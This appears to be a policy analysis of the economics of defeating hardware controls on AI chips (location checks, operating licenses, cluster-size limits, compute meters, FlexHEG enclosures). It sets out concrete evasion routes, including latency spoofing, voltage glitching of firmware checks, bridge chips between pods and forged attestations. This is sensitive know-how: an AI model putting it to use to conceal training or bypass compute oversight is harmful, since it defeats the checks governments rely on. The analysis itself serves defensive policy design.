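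### Do the alternatives make locks pointless?

There are so many other ways to get compute that, for buyers small enough to rent below the November threshold, a lock would probably only annoy the honest ones. A well-connected company might be able to get even 10,000 H100s' worth of compute by combining two or three routes.

A frontier training run is much harder to supply. The 58,000 B300s needed to repeat Grok 4's training in 100 days equal about 132,000 H100s. That is almost as much as the alleged Super Micro scheme bought in two years, and more than a quarter of the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates all smugglers brought into China in 2025. It is also about a third of Huawei's estimated 2026 output, or two-thirds if customers can use only half as much of the chips' peak speed. Renting that much abroad without a license would take 175 separate data centers.

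Other Chinese developers want the same chips, so no single buyer can have the whole supply. The routes can also fail together, since an investigation in Malaysia might stop both a smuggling network and the data centers that rent to Chinese customers. A buyer who collected H100s, B300s and Huawei chips from different sources would have trouble training on them together, as xAI did with Colossus 1.

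A buyer who has used up the cheap routes has to compare breaking chips with the next available route, which may be far more expensive. Suppose a developer needs the full 132,000 H100-equivalents and can get 90,000 through all the other routes combined. The remaining 42,000 equal about 18,500 B300s. If the developer can buy locked B300s for $70,000 each and values each at $375,000 unlocked, breaking them would pay off at a fixed cost of up to $5.5 billion.

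## Which governance functions are most valuable to defeat?

The worked example assumes that tampering turns a useless chip into a working one. This is true only when the attacker defeats an operating license. Defeating a location check or a compute meter gives the attacker something different, which is often worth less.

The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* separates oversight mechanisms, such as location checks and metering, from enforcement mechanisms, such as licenses and limits on cluster size. Defeating an enforcement mechanism unlocks compute that the chip would otherwise have withheld, while defeating an oversight mechanism only keeps information from the authorities, so the gain depends on what they would have done with it. The gain also depends on how many chips the attacker has to break, how long the break must last and whether it must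 stay secret.

### Location verification

A landmark server can rule out distant countries using only the speed of light. To locate a chip more precisely, the verifier measures the delay from several servers and draws a circle around each. The chip should be where the circles overlap. According to O'Gara and colleagues, some schemes convert delay to distance using typical internet speeds, which an attacker can beat with a private fiber line. If a message normally takes 15 milliseconds to reach a chip 1,000 kilometers away and return, a direct fiber line could cut that to about 10, and the verifier would place the chip only about 670 kilometers away. An attacker could also tamper with the servers' clocks or use a stolen key to answer from another device.

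False location reports don't make the chip more useful. The attacker gains only by avoiding the losses that detection would bring, which are zero if the authorities do nothing about a missing chip. If they stop sales to the company that lost it, a smuggler could set up another shell company for a few thousand dollars, but might lose the shipments still on order. Suppose a smuggler plans to send 5,000 chips through one company in five equal shipments, earning $35,000 per chip, roughly what prosecutors in Taiwan alleged in their case. If discovery that the first shipment had disappeared would end the business, false location reports protect the $140 million profit on the other four. The same reports are worth little to the Chinese buyer, because American authorities can't easily seize the buyer's chips.

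If the manufacturer also refuses to renew the operating license of a missing chip, a false location report becomes worth as much as the license. The Chip Security Act doesn't require licenses, so for now a false report is worth less than that.

The smuggler would need a secret key from every diverted chip, or a way to make a few devices respond on behalf of all of them. The deception has to stay hidden until the buyer has paid for the last shipment.

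A chip that stops responding is harder for the authorities to interpret than one that reports a wrong location. O'Gara and colleagues suggest treating a chip as being in a forbidden country unless the measurements rule that out. But a chip may also be silent because it has broken or because it is in a secure data center with no internet connection. At the rate technicians replaced H100s on the Delta supercomputer, an operator with 10,000 chips would lose about 82 a year. A dishonest operator could report 82 working chips as broken and sell them in China for about $31 million at December's asking prices. In *Part II* of a report on hardware guarantees for AI chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) likewise expect firms facing random inspections to tamper with only a few devices, which they could plausibly report as lost. An authority could make it harder to falsely report chips as broken by requiring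 owners to hand over the broken ones.

### Operating licenses

In offline licensing, a chip slows down or stops once it has used up the computation its license allows. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, each signed license names one chip, so the owner can't copy the license to other chips, and carries a serial number, so the owner can't use it twice. The chip's meter counts clock cycles or some other measure of work.

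In a version of licensing from the research organization RAND, which Ansari summarizes, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. By the earlier estimate, a rented B300 would bring in about $50,000 a year after allowing for idle time. At 1% of its speed, it would bring in about $500 and cost $11,300 to run. Defeating the license therefore gains the full value of the chip's remaining use.

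Forging a signature is impractical, so an attacker would look for a weakness elsewhere. A meter that always read zero would make one license last forever, and a chip that ignored the order to slow down wouldn't need a license at all. Petrie's earlier design, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), would use a firmware update to add licensing to existing chips that have certain security features. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker with physical access could replace such firmware, then disturb the chip's voltage just as it checks the new firmware's signature. The attacker might have to do this on every chip, and perhaps at every restart.

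A license break pays off from the first server. A server with eight unlocked B300s could save a Chinese company $3 million at December's asking price. The break has to last as long as the company wants to use the chips, which could be years. But it doesn't have to stay secret if the chips are offline and out of the manufacturer's reach.

For a short project, the owner may not need to tamper with the chips. A meter that counts clock cycles stops when the chip is off. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner could therefore secretly leave chips idle and save up their allowances. Three months of saved allowances on 58,000 B300s would cover most of the 100 days needed to repeat Grok 4's training. Licenses that expired on a fixed date would prevent this, but each chip would then need a clock that its owner couldn't alter.

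### Limits on cluster size

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed selling chips in "fixed sets". O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, explain that the manufacturer assembles chips into groups called pods. Each chip exchanges data quickly within its pod but only slowly with anything outside it. The chips also test for unauthorized changes, such as an extra chip or altered firmware, and stop working if they detect any.

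*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests pods of about 128 chips, large enough to run finished models efficiently, with outside connections slow enough to make large training runs take perhaps 100 times as long. Ansari mentions a proposed limit of less than 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod, from a request for comment by BIS, the export control agency. The fast links on an H100 carry 900 gigabytes per second. CNAS proposed an adjustable cap. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that restricting networking in this way could reduce the need to deny countries the chips altogether.

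Defeating the limit is worth the difference in value between one large cluster and many small pods. In the earlier example, 58,000 B300s could each earn $11,000 in net rent over 100 days, or $52,000 if they trained a successful frontier model together. They could still earn the rent if they were divided into 453 pods of 128, so defeating the limit would add about $41,000 per chip, or $2.4 billion in total. It would add nothing for a company with only one pod.

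The attacker might not have to break all 58,000 chips. In data parallelism, each pod trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the pods regularly average their changes. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could carry these averages between pods.

A rough calculation shows how much a bridge could help. Suppose the model has a trillion weights, each update takes up two bytes per weight, and training requires 100,000 exchanges:

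- At 1 gigabyte per second for the whole pod, sending the 2 terabytes in each exchange takes about 33 minutes, so the exchanges take more than six years in total.
- With one bridge per pod running at 100 gigabytes per second, which is as fast as a modern network card, each exchange takes 20 seconds and all of them take about 23 days.

The attacker would have to break 453 chips, fewer than 1% of the total. Even at $500,000 per broken chip, this would cost about $3,900 for each chip in the cluster, compared with a gain of $41,000. A cost per broken chip that would easily deter someone from breaking licenses might therefore not deter them from breaking a limit on cluster size.

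The limit could also fail without tampering if its designers set it badly. If the limit of 1 gigabyte per second applied to each chip instead of the whole pod, the 128 chips could share the work and finish an exchange in about 16 seconds. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which limits would prevent frontier training while still allowing legitimate work.

Encryption would make it harder to connect unauthorized equipment, because each chip would give its keys only to approved partners. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything on an H100's fast links would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's total. But encryption wouldn't stop a compromised chip that held valid keys. Attackers might also exploit repairs, because a pod that accepts replacements for broken chips might accept chips they have modified.

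Better training methods may eventually make bridges unnecessary. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include fixed sets in their plan for pausing large training runs. But Ansari notes that they consider the sets' long-term usefulness increasingly questionable because of these methods. If the methods work for the largest models, defeating a cluster-size limit will be worth much less, because the alternative will be cheap.

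A bridge has to work only for the length of the training run, about 100 days in this example. It must also stay hidden for that time if the authorities could interrupt the run. A fix after that would come too late, because the developer would already have the model.

### Compute meters and workload attestation

A compute meter signs its count with a secret key. The verifier, who already has the matching public key, can check that the count came from that chip. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers, but he considers them the weakest basis for a meter because Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them.

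A total for each chip doesn't show which calculation the chip was part of. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data center to run finished models and 20% for training, when the whole facility is training one model. The developer could also describe one long training run as several unrelated short ones.

They solve this by attaching a record to the data that chips exchange. The record lists every chip whose work could have contributed to the data and how many operations each has performed. A chip that receives the data adds any new chips to its own record. If a chip is already listed, the receiving chip keeps the higher of the two operation counts, so no work counts twice.

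A cheater could still disguise the results of an earlier run as ordinary training data. To prevent this, the system would accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had vouched for it or had seen its digital fingerprint several months earlier. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 in stages would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

Workload attestation could also show whether a developer used a forbidden dataset or performed a required safety test. An attacker who falsified either type of report could conceal a training run. If the authorities would otherwise have stopped the run, falsifying the report would be worth as much as defeating a cluster-size limit, which is $2.4 billion in the same example. If they would only have fined the developer $100 million, it would be worth at most that amount.

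An attacker could forge reports for chips they never physically touched. The Intel key that researchers extracted in 2025 could sign reports for any processor, so one compromised machine was enough. Forgery would be harder if the verifier kept a list of every chip's own key. To make a Grok 4-sized run on 58,000 chips look like 10^26 operations, a fifth of the true total, the attacker would have to falsify reports from 80% of the chips, or 46,400.

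Linking the chips' records could let the attacker compromise fewer chips, though this is an inference from the design. A compromised chip between two parts of a cluster could presumably erase the data's history and pass the data on as though it had taken very little computation to produce. Every uncompromised chip that received the data would then report too low a total.

Some cheating requires no tampering. O'Gara and colleagues mention adding irrelevant calculations so that training looks like other work, or splitting a training run among several cloud companies. Both methods waste some compute, but an attacker would prefer them if the wasted compute cost less than tampering.

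False reports have to stay secret for longer than any other kind of tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest that authorities keep old usage records and re-examine them as detection improves, so a forgery that went unnoticed during training could be discovered years later. People involved can also expose the scheme. Petrie and Aarne compare it with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees.

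### FlexHEG: several functions behind one lock

Designers could protect each function separately or protect them all with one mechanism. The best-known proposal for a single mechanism is the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or FlexHEG. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) developed the proposal, and Petrie and Aarne described the technical options in more detail in 2025.

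FlexHEG seals one or more accelerators inside a secure enclosure with a small computer called the guarantee processor. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through a component that the guarantee processor controls. The processor can therefore count operations, decide which other chips may exchange data with the accelerator, and stop the accelerator when a license expires. It can also answer location checks. New rules take effect only if enough members of a chosen group, such as the governments that signed a treaty, approve them with digital signatures.

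The enclosure contains sensors, such as a mesh of fine wires whose electrical resistance changes if somebody cuts it, and a battery that keeps them running when the power is off. Visible damage may be enough if inspectors only need to verify past use, but to enforce a rule, the enclosure has to destroy the chip before the attacker can reach the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest doing this with a surge of voltage, thousands of tiny switches that permanently change the chip's circuits, or a small amount of nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy the circuits.

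A single lock gives engineers one place to strengthen and auditors one small processor to examine. But it is also the single target that Ansari warned about, and breaking it defeats every function. Petrie's off-switch blocks instead spread the protection across the whole chip.

The enclosure has to be strong enough to protect the most valuable function inside it. Opening it might be worth $35,000 per chip to a smuggler if it protected only a location check, but up to $375,000 if it also protected an operating license. Designers may not know how much opening it will eventually be worth when they sell the chip, because an update can add functions later. Sharing an enclosure does make the less valuable functions harder to defeat, since a smuggler who only wanted to fake a location would have to open an enclosure strong enough to protect a license.

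The number of accelerators in each enclosure also affects the payoff. Petrie and Aarne note that a larger enclosure is probably faster to design and install, but opening it gives the attacker access to everything inside. Suppose it costs $500,000 to open an enclosure without triggering its defenses. That is more than the $375,000 alternative if each accelerator has its own enclosure, but only about $7,000 per chip if one enclosure holds a rack of 72. Under the worked example's other assumptions, opening the rack would have to cost more than $19 million to make the break unprofitable at every scale. The attacker would also risk more on each attempt, because a mistake could destroy all 72 chips, worth about $5 million in total.

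These opening costs are made up. Petrie and Aarne believe states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, but find the cost per device hard to estimate.

### A ranking by attacker

The next table summarizes the payoff for each function. It treats meters and attestation together because both conceal what a chip is doing.

| Function | What a break gains | Chips to break | How long it must last | Must it stay secret? |
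|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | The avoided cost of detection | Every diverted chip, unless one device can answer for many | Until the smuggler has sold the last shipment | Yes |
| Operating license | The chip's whole remaining use | Every chip used, unless the attacker steals the signing key | As long as the owner uses the chip | Not if the chip is offline and out of reach |
| Cluster-size limit | The extra value of one large cluster | Possibly one or a few per pod | One training run | Only until training ends |
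| Meter or attestation | A concealed training run | From one to most of the cluster | One training run | Yes, possibly for years |

The value of defeating each function depends on the attacker. The following ranking is an inference from the mechanisms and illustrative figures above, not a published finding. Ansari's taxonomy grades mechanisms by how close they are to working, not by how valuable they are to defeat.

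| Function | Firm in a restricted country | Reseller | Treaty party cheating secretly | Treaty party leaving openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating license | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Cluster-size limit | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Location verification | 3 | 2 | 3 | No value |
| Meter or attestation | 4 | 4 | 1 | No value |

For a firm in a restricted country, the license requirement is the most valuable function to defeat, because the firm can do almost nothing with an unlicensed chip. Defeating the cluster-size limit matters only if the firm has more than one pod and wants to train a large model. False location reports mainly help the firm's supplier, though the firm benefits if the supplier stays in business. The meter is the least valuable to defeat, because the firm has no reason to send anyone its readings unless it needs them to renew a license. A domestic developer that wants to exceed a limit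 on training runs already has licensed chips, so it has most to gain from defeating the meter or the cluster-size limit.

A license break is the most valuable to the reseller because every customer needs it, including one who buys a single server. Defeating the location function comes second because the reseller may depend on a front company that the exporter still trusts. Few customers want enough chips to need a larger cluster, and customers outside the law's reach have little use for forged reports.

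A state that secretly cheats on a treaty already has licensed chips and wants the other parties to keep believing it is complying. False meter readings or attestations would directly support that belief. If the treaty also limits cluster size, the state has to defeat that limit before it can train a large model. Faking the chips' locations would help it move them to a secret data center. Defeating the licensing function would gain it the least, as long as the other parties kept renewing its licenses.

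If the state leaves the treaty openly, the other parties will presumably stop renewing its licenses, and the license becomes the most valuable function to defeat. Forged reports and false locations no longer matter, because the state has nothing left to hide. A state that planned to cheat first and leave later would need to defeat both the meter and the license. If FlexHEG protected both, the state could develop one break for the secret training run and keep using it after leaving.

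## Why do market prices mislead when the attacker is a state?

A company that breaks a chip lock will eventually run out of money unless the compute is worth more than it paid. A government can pay for the same break out of taxes and never earn anything from it. Rental and gray-market prices are therefore a poor guide to what a government will spend, and can be too low or too high. A government might pay billions for compute that would rent for far less, or turn away foreign chips that its own companies are eager to buy.

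### Where the commercial comparison breaks down

The thief in Schechter and Smith's model stops when the expected loot no longer covers the expected cost. A state can buy computing power the way it buys a submarine, without expecting revenue. It may want that power to design weapons, search a rival's software for flaws or analyze intercepted messages.

States also care about their position relative to a rival. Suppose 58,000 unlocked chips produce a model that would earn a company $1 billion after other costs, or about $17,000 per chip. Suppose the same model would cost a rival state $4 billion in lost military advantage. A government that counted the rival's whole loss as its own gain would value the model at $5 billion, or about $86,000 per chip. A lock that deters a company could therefore be far too weak to deter that government.

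Rivalry can lead a state to tamper even when it would prefer that nobody did. O'Gara and colleagues describe how competitors who suspect each other of breaking the rules fear falling behind if they comply. Locks that both sides trusted would reduce that fear. The value to a state of breaking a lock therefore depends partly on how well it thinks its rival's locks are working.

Legal penalties are also less effective against a state. A court can imprison a smuggler or fine a company, but it can do little to a foreign government. The expected penalty in the break-even condition, P, therefore depends on how other governments respond. It might be close to zero for a state that already faces every sanction its rivals are willing to impose.

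For a party to a treaty, P could be very large. Suppose a state's companies run a million licensed B300s, each worth about $39,000 a year after running costs. If the other parties discovered cheating and stopped renewing the licenses, the state would lose about $39 billion a year, unless its tampering method could also bypass the licenses. Even a 10% chance of losing one year's use would be an expected penalty of $3.9 billion.

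### What states have spent

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attackers by the resources they can put into a single operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the same scale, which has five levels. The top three are:

| Type of operation | Roughly equivalent to | Budget | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime syndicate | 10 experienced professionals for several months | Up to $1 million | Many criminal groups |
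| Standard operation by a leading state | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million | Over 100 a year for the most capable states |
| Top-priority state operation | 1,000 people for years | Up to $1 billion | A handful |

RAND developed these categories with security experts to describe the theft of AI models. They are not records of actual spending or estimates of the cost of breaking a chip. States can also use infrastructure and access that took decades to build, so a company with the same budget would achieve less.

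The $20 million fixed cost in the worked example is twice the budget for a standard state operation. A leading state could easily afford it, but would have to value the chips more than two other targets it could attack with the same money. The limit for a top-priority operation is $1 billion, the same budget as the attacker that Petrie's off-switch design is meant to resist.

A company might also be willing to spend $1 billion. At the gray-market price of $375,000 per chip, the attacker in the worked example saves $295,000 on each chip before fixed costs, so a $1 billion break would pay for itself at about 3,400 chips. The difference between a company and a state is clearer when compute is cheap. If a company could rent equivalent chips for $103,000 each, it would need about 43,000 chips to justify the same break. A state that wanted secrecy might pay for the break to get only 10,000 chips,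 even though this would cost about $770 million more than renting them.

Intelligence agencies have spent this much on a single target before. In 1974, the CIA's Project Azorian used a purpose-built ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine from a depth of about 5 kilometers in the Pacific. William McAfee, a State Department official who assisted the committee that approved covert operations, recalled in an oral history (ADST, 2016) that the CIA first presented the project as a $28 million research program. He said the committee approved it step by step, and the cost eventually reached $300 million to $400 million.

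The full cost is still secret. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, later estimates go as high as $500 million in 1974 dollars. Adjusted for consumer prices, $300 million to $500 million then is roughly $2 billion to $3.3 billion today. The CIA could not have used a market price to judge whether part of a submarine was worth that much.

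Approving a project in stages can lead a state to spend far more than it would have agreed to at the start, because at each stage officials compare only the remaining cost with the hoped-for result. If the $20 million break in the worked example overran as badly as Azorian did at McAfee's upper figure, it would cost about $290 million, and a defender who assumed the attacker would give up at $20 million would be wrong.

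Governments also spend heavily to avoid needing foreign chips. In May 2024, China established the third phase of its national semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion. At $70,000 each, that would buy roughly 680,000 B300s. The fund supports the entire chip industry and takes shares that may earn a return, so only part of the amount can be counted as the price of strategic independence. But it shows that China will pay for an assured supply of chips even when it could get more compute sooner by buying abroad, if sellers were allowed to deliver.

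### Pricing a lead of a few months

A state might tamper with chips to have a better AI model than its rival for six months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen training methods could save an adversary years of AI development, but they leave others to judge which methods are worth the cost of protecting.

Expressing the value of a lead as a share of military spending helps show the difficulty. Suppose a state spends $250 billion a year on its military, about the size of China's official 2025 budget, and already owns 58,000 governed chips. Suppose also that each working chip costs about $36,000 before fixed costs, as in the earlier example of an attacker who owned its chips. The next table ignores penalties and cheaper alternatives.

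| Value of the lead, as a share of one year's military budget | Total value | Value per chip | Fixed cost needed to deter the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $250 million | $4,300 | None, since the break never pays |
| 1% | $2.5 billion | $43,000 | About $440 million |
| 10% | $25 billion | $431,000 | About $23 billion |

If estimates of the value of a six-month lead range from 1% to 10%, estimates of how much the break must cost differ by a factor of fifty. There is no market price to settle the disagreement, because states don't sell such leads to each other.

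The value also depends on what the state can do with the model. A model that finds flaws in a rival's computer networks might be extremely valuable until the rival fixes them. A slightly better model for planning supply routes might make no difference if the army takes two years to adopt it. A short lead could grow if the model speeds up research on its successor. It could also disappear if the rival responds by tampering with its own chips. Officials in the same government could reasonably disagree about all of this and would have good reason to keep their estimates secret.

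### Limits on what a state will pay

There are limits to what states will pay. Cost overruns nearly ended Azorian early on, according to the National Security Archive, and McAfee thought officials would have asked more questions if they had known the final price at the start.

RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. A $1 billion break would cost more than a full year of that spending. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, so the same project spread over four years would take about 7% of that budget each year. The department could afford that, but the break would have to compete with its other projects.

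A state may find specialists harder to get than money. In 2024, RAND reported that the head of the FBI had implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, but few hackers can edit the circuits of a leading AI chip. The top-priority operation RAND describes needs expertise years ahead of published research. A state that assigned its best hardware specialists to AI chips would have to take them off other targets, such as a rival's encrypted communications. That lost work doesn't appear in a budget, but it could be the main reason a state decided against tampering with the chips.

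States also have alternatives that companies lack, such as espionage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain each year. A state that stole a year's worth of a rival's improvements could therefore make 20,000 chips about as useful as 60,000. If the theft took a standard $10 million operation, it would cost much less than unlocking 40,000 chips.

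The security experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought attackers at every level could feasibly recruit or exploit insiders. But stolen methods make each chip more productive, so a state that had them might also want more chips. Spying is a cheap alternative to breaking the chips' controls only if the state is satisfied with the model it can train on the chips it already has.

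### Beijing's restrictions on permitted chips

China's treatment of legal Nvidia chips is the best evidence that a state may value foreign compute below its market price. After Beijing told companies in 2025 to stop buying Nvidia chips because of security concerns, about 700,000 H20s that Washington had cleared for sale sat idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. Quartz's *China is banning its tech firms from buying Nvidia's chips* reports that China's internet regulator ordered companies that September to cancel orders for another permitted chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. By October, customs teams were inspecting data center hardware at major ports, according to Tom's Hardware's *China issues port crackdown on all Nvidia AI chip imports, says report*.

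Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that when Washington agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200, Chinese regulators considered requiring buyers to purchase Chinese accelerators as well. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, and the reported plans would allow fewer than 200,000 in total.

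The chips in Hong Kong have about as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, and about 50% more than Huawei's expected output for 2026. Chinese companies clearly want them. CNA reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland in October, or over $110,000 per chip. That was about three times the price a year earlier.

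Beijing's rules may also be harder to evade than Washington's. One way to get restricted chips into China is to hide them in servers that customs officers will let through. A trader quoted by Diario Financiero said nobody dared to do this on a large scale, because people could defy American rules but not Chinese ones. A defender who used the gray-market price to estimate what the Chinese government would pay would be measuring companies' demand for chips that that government was helping to keep scarce.

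Beijing may still value compute highly despite the restrictions. It could be giving up computing power now to build an industry that Washington can't cut off, or withholding approval to gain leverage in trade talks. The quotas reportedly favor training and leave more of the work of running finished models to Chinese chips, which suggests Beijing still wants Nvidia's chips for training, where its own are weakest.

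Governed chips would worsen China's dependence on foreign chips, since a foreign authority could disable them. Beijing might therefore want even fewer governed chips than it wants H200s. But breaking the controls would remove that foreign authority's power over the chips, so China could refuse to buy licensed chips at the market price and still pay generously to unlock the ones it already had, especially if its armed forces needed them.

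### Ansari's standard for each attacker

Since no single price describes every attacker, Ansari proposes different standards of protection for different attackers. The table summarizes his three tiers.

| Attacker | Likely methods | Standard of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial firm | Altering firmware, disguising workloads, exploiting flaws in the license check | Breaking the rule costs more than following it |
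| Well-resourced non-state group | Measuring a chip's power use to extract secrets, or disturbing its voltage, on selected chips | Breaking the rule costs more than following it |
| State | Editing or probing circuits, reverse engineering, compromising the supply chain | An attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find |

Ansari argues that signed firmware and secure startup, which some leading chips already have, could in principle stop most commercial attackers. Non-state groups are harder to stop because they can buy the equipment to measure or disturb a chip. Defenses against these methods take up considerable space on the chips in bank cards, so he doubts that the 40,000 transistors in each of Petrie's security blocks would be enough once designers added them.

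The standard for firms and non-state groups works best when they can comply with the rule. A developer that needs a paid operating license can compare the fee with the cost of breaking the lock. A Chinese company that can't get a license at any price can only compare that cost with its other options, so breaking the lock has to cost more than the cheapest of them.

The boundary between the tiers is also weak, because a state could give a domestic company a finished method for breaking a lock. The lock might then fail against that company even if it met Ansari's standard for commercial firms.

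For states, Ansari's standard is tamper evidence, which suits a treaty with inspections but not smuggled chips in a Chinese data center.

### Do attacks on individual chips scale?

Ansari accepts that a state can edit the circuits of one chip, but says that doing so to thousands would be economically implausible. He doesn't give a cost, but the claim can be tested with the figures already used for ion beam machines. Suppose a state wants to unlock 10,000 chips, machine time costs $300 an hour, and each machine runs 8,000 hours a year.

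| Machine time per chip | Machines needed to finish in a year | Cost per chip | Total cost of machine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | $300 | $3 million |
| 10 hours | 13 | $3,000 | $30 million |
| 100 hours | 125 | $30,000 | $300 million |
| 833 hours | About 1,040 | $250,000 | $2.5 billion |

The last row is the earlier example of 5,000 edits at ten minutes each. Ansari is right about a chip like that, since the work would cost two and a half times as much as RAND's largest operation and require more than a thousand machines. But if disabling the lock took only one or two edits, a leading state, or even a large company, could easily afford to unlock 10,000 chips. Research, failed edits and ruined chips would add to these costs, but would probably not change the result in the first two rows. Whether the attack scales depends on how many places on the chip the attacker has to change,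 which the designer decides.

Some attacks don't require opening every chip. A state could take apart a few to find a shared flaw in the license check, then use software to exploit it on the rest. To defeat a limit on cluster size, it might need to break only the 453 bridge chips in the earlier example, which would cost about $113 million at $250,000 of machine time each.

Ansari considers supply-chain compromise a more serious threat from states than editing individual chips. An agent at the designer, the factory or the packaging plant could insert a hidden flaw into every chip in a production run. The attack might be expensive to arrange, but it would cost almost nothing per chip.

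It could also defeat the standard that Ansari sets for states. A chip that left the factory with a hidden flaw would have no broken seal or scratched surface. Inspectors would have to compare its circuits with a design they trusted, and they might still miss a flaw added to the design itself.

Ordinary tampering would be easier to find, because inspectors could examine a random sample. If a state had altered 10% of its chips, examining 29 would give inspectors about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. For the same chance of finding at least one of the 453 bridges among 58,000 chips, they would need to examine about 380. If each examination destroyed a $70,000 chip, that would cost about $27 million. These estimates assume that inspectors always recognize tampering and that the state can't influence which chips they choose.

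### Quantity and time in nuclear safeguards

Ansari compares his standard for states to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons. The IAEA bases its goals on a "significant quantity" of material rather than on what plutonium would sell for. A significant quantity is roughly the amount a state might need for one nuclear bomb, including what is lost in processing. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms.

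The agency also has goals for how quickly inspectors should detect that such a quantity is missing. The traditional goal is one month for separated plutonium, because a state could make it into bomb components within weeks, and one year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

A treaty on AI could set similar goals without deciding what a lead was worth. It would have to specify a forbidden computation and then ask how many chips could complete it before inspectors noticed. If a run needs C chip-days and inspectors would notice the chips were missing or misused within T days, a state could finish in time with C/T chips. Repeating Grok 4's training on B300s takes about 5.8 million chip-days, assuming the same efficiency as before:

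| Time before inspectors notice | B300s needed to finish first |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 193,000 |
| 90 days | 64,000 |
| 1 year | 16,000 |

An authority that could detect misuse within 90 days would therefore need to be confident that no state had 64,000 or more B300s doing forbidden work. If it checked only once a year, it would need to rule out groups a quarter of that size. More frequent inspections could partly make up for weaker locks.

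A threshold is easier to set for plutonium than for chips. A state with half the plutonium it needs for a bomb gains nothing by waiting, but a state with half as many chips can finish the same training run in twice the time. Physics also sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, while developers keep finding ways to train models with less compute. If the compute needed kept halving every eight months, a state could train an equivalent model after two years with an eighth as many chips, or 8,000 instead of 64,000 in the 90-day case. The authority would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would put more harmless users above it.

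Ansari points out other differences. Plutonium is radioactive, so border detectors can help find it, but nothing similar reveals a hidden chip. States also spent decades building the nuclear inspection system, and they may not have that long for AI. A forbidden training run produces a file that a state can copy and keep even if it gives back every chip, although copying the largest models may be easier to notice because they take up terabytes.

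The IAEA also operates with the consent of the states it inspects and can't shut down a reactor remotely. An operating license on AI chips could give a treaty body more power than the IAEA has ever had. Some states might accept inspections but refuse the license, so an agreement that includes it could be harder to negotiate, even though it would be more enforceable.

Experts disagree about whether hardware could verify such a treaty at all. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates ranging from tens of millions of dollars and two years of work to "total impossibility". According to the report, some states could probably defeat the confidential computing features in current chips. One option it suggests is neutral data centers that rival states would build and guard together, so that none of them would have the private access to the hardware that most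 physical attacks require.

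## How much tamper resistance is enough?

Petrie and Aarne consider a chip lock secure enough if breaking it would cost most attackers more than they would gain in most circumstances. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, saying it raised the cost of secret violations despite imperfect verification. It is a poor precedent because the convention has no formal inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program for years after joining. But the standard is sensible, and market prices give a rough idea of what it would require.

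### Three attackers at December 2026 prices

Consider a firm that needs 1,000 chips, a reseller that wants to unlock 20,000 and a state that wants 100,000. Suppose the United States allows locked B300s into China, so all three can buy them at the American price of $69,000. An unlocked B300 on the Chinese gray market costs $375,000. As in the worked example, applying the break costs $2,000 per chip and 90% of the chips survive, so each working chip costs about $78,900 before the fixed cost. The table adds the fixed cost and assumes no penalty.

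| Fixed cost of the break | Firm, 1,000 chips | Reseller, 20,000 chips | State, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $79,900 | $78,900 | $78,900 |
| $10 million | $88,900 | $79,400 | $79,000 |
| $100 million | $178,900 | $83,900 | $79,900 |
| $1 billion | $1,078,900 | $128,900 | $88,900 |

With a fixed development cost of $1 billion, the firm would do better to buy unlocked chips than to tamper, but the reseller and the state would not. That cost adds just $10,000 per chip for the state, so a high development cost can't protect a large fleet by itself. If the fixed cost were the only obstacle, it would have to exceed about $296 million to deter the firm, $5.9 billion to deter the reseller and $30 billion to deter the state.

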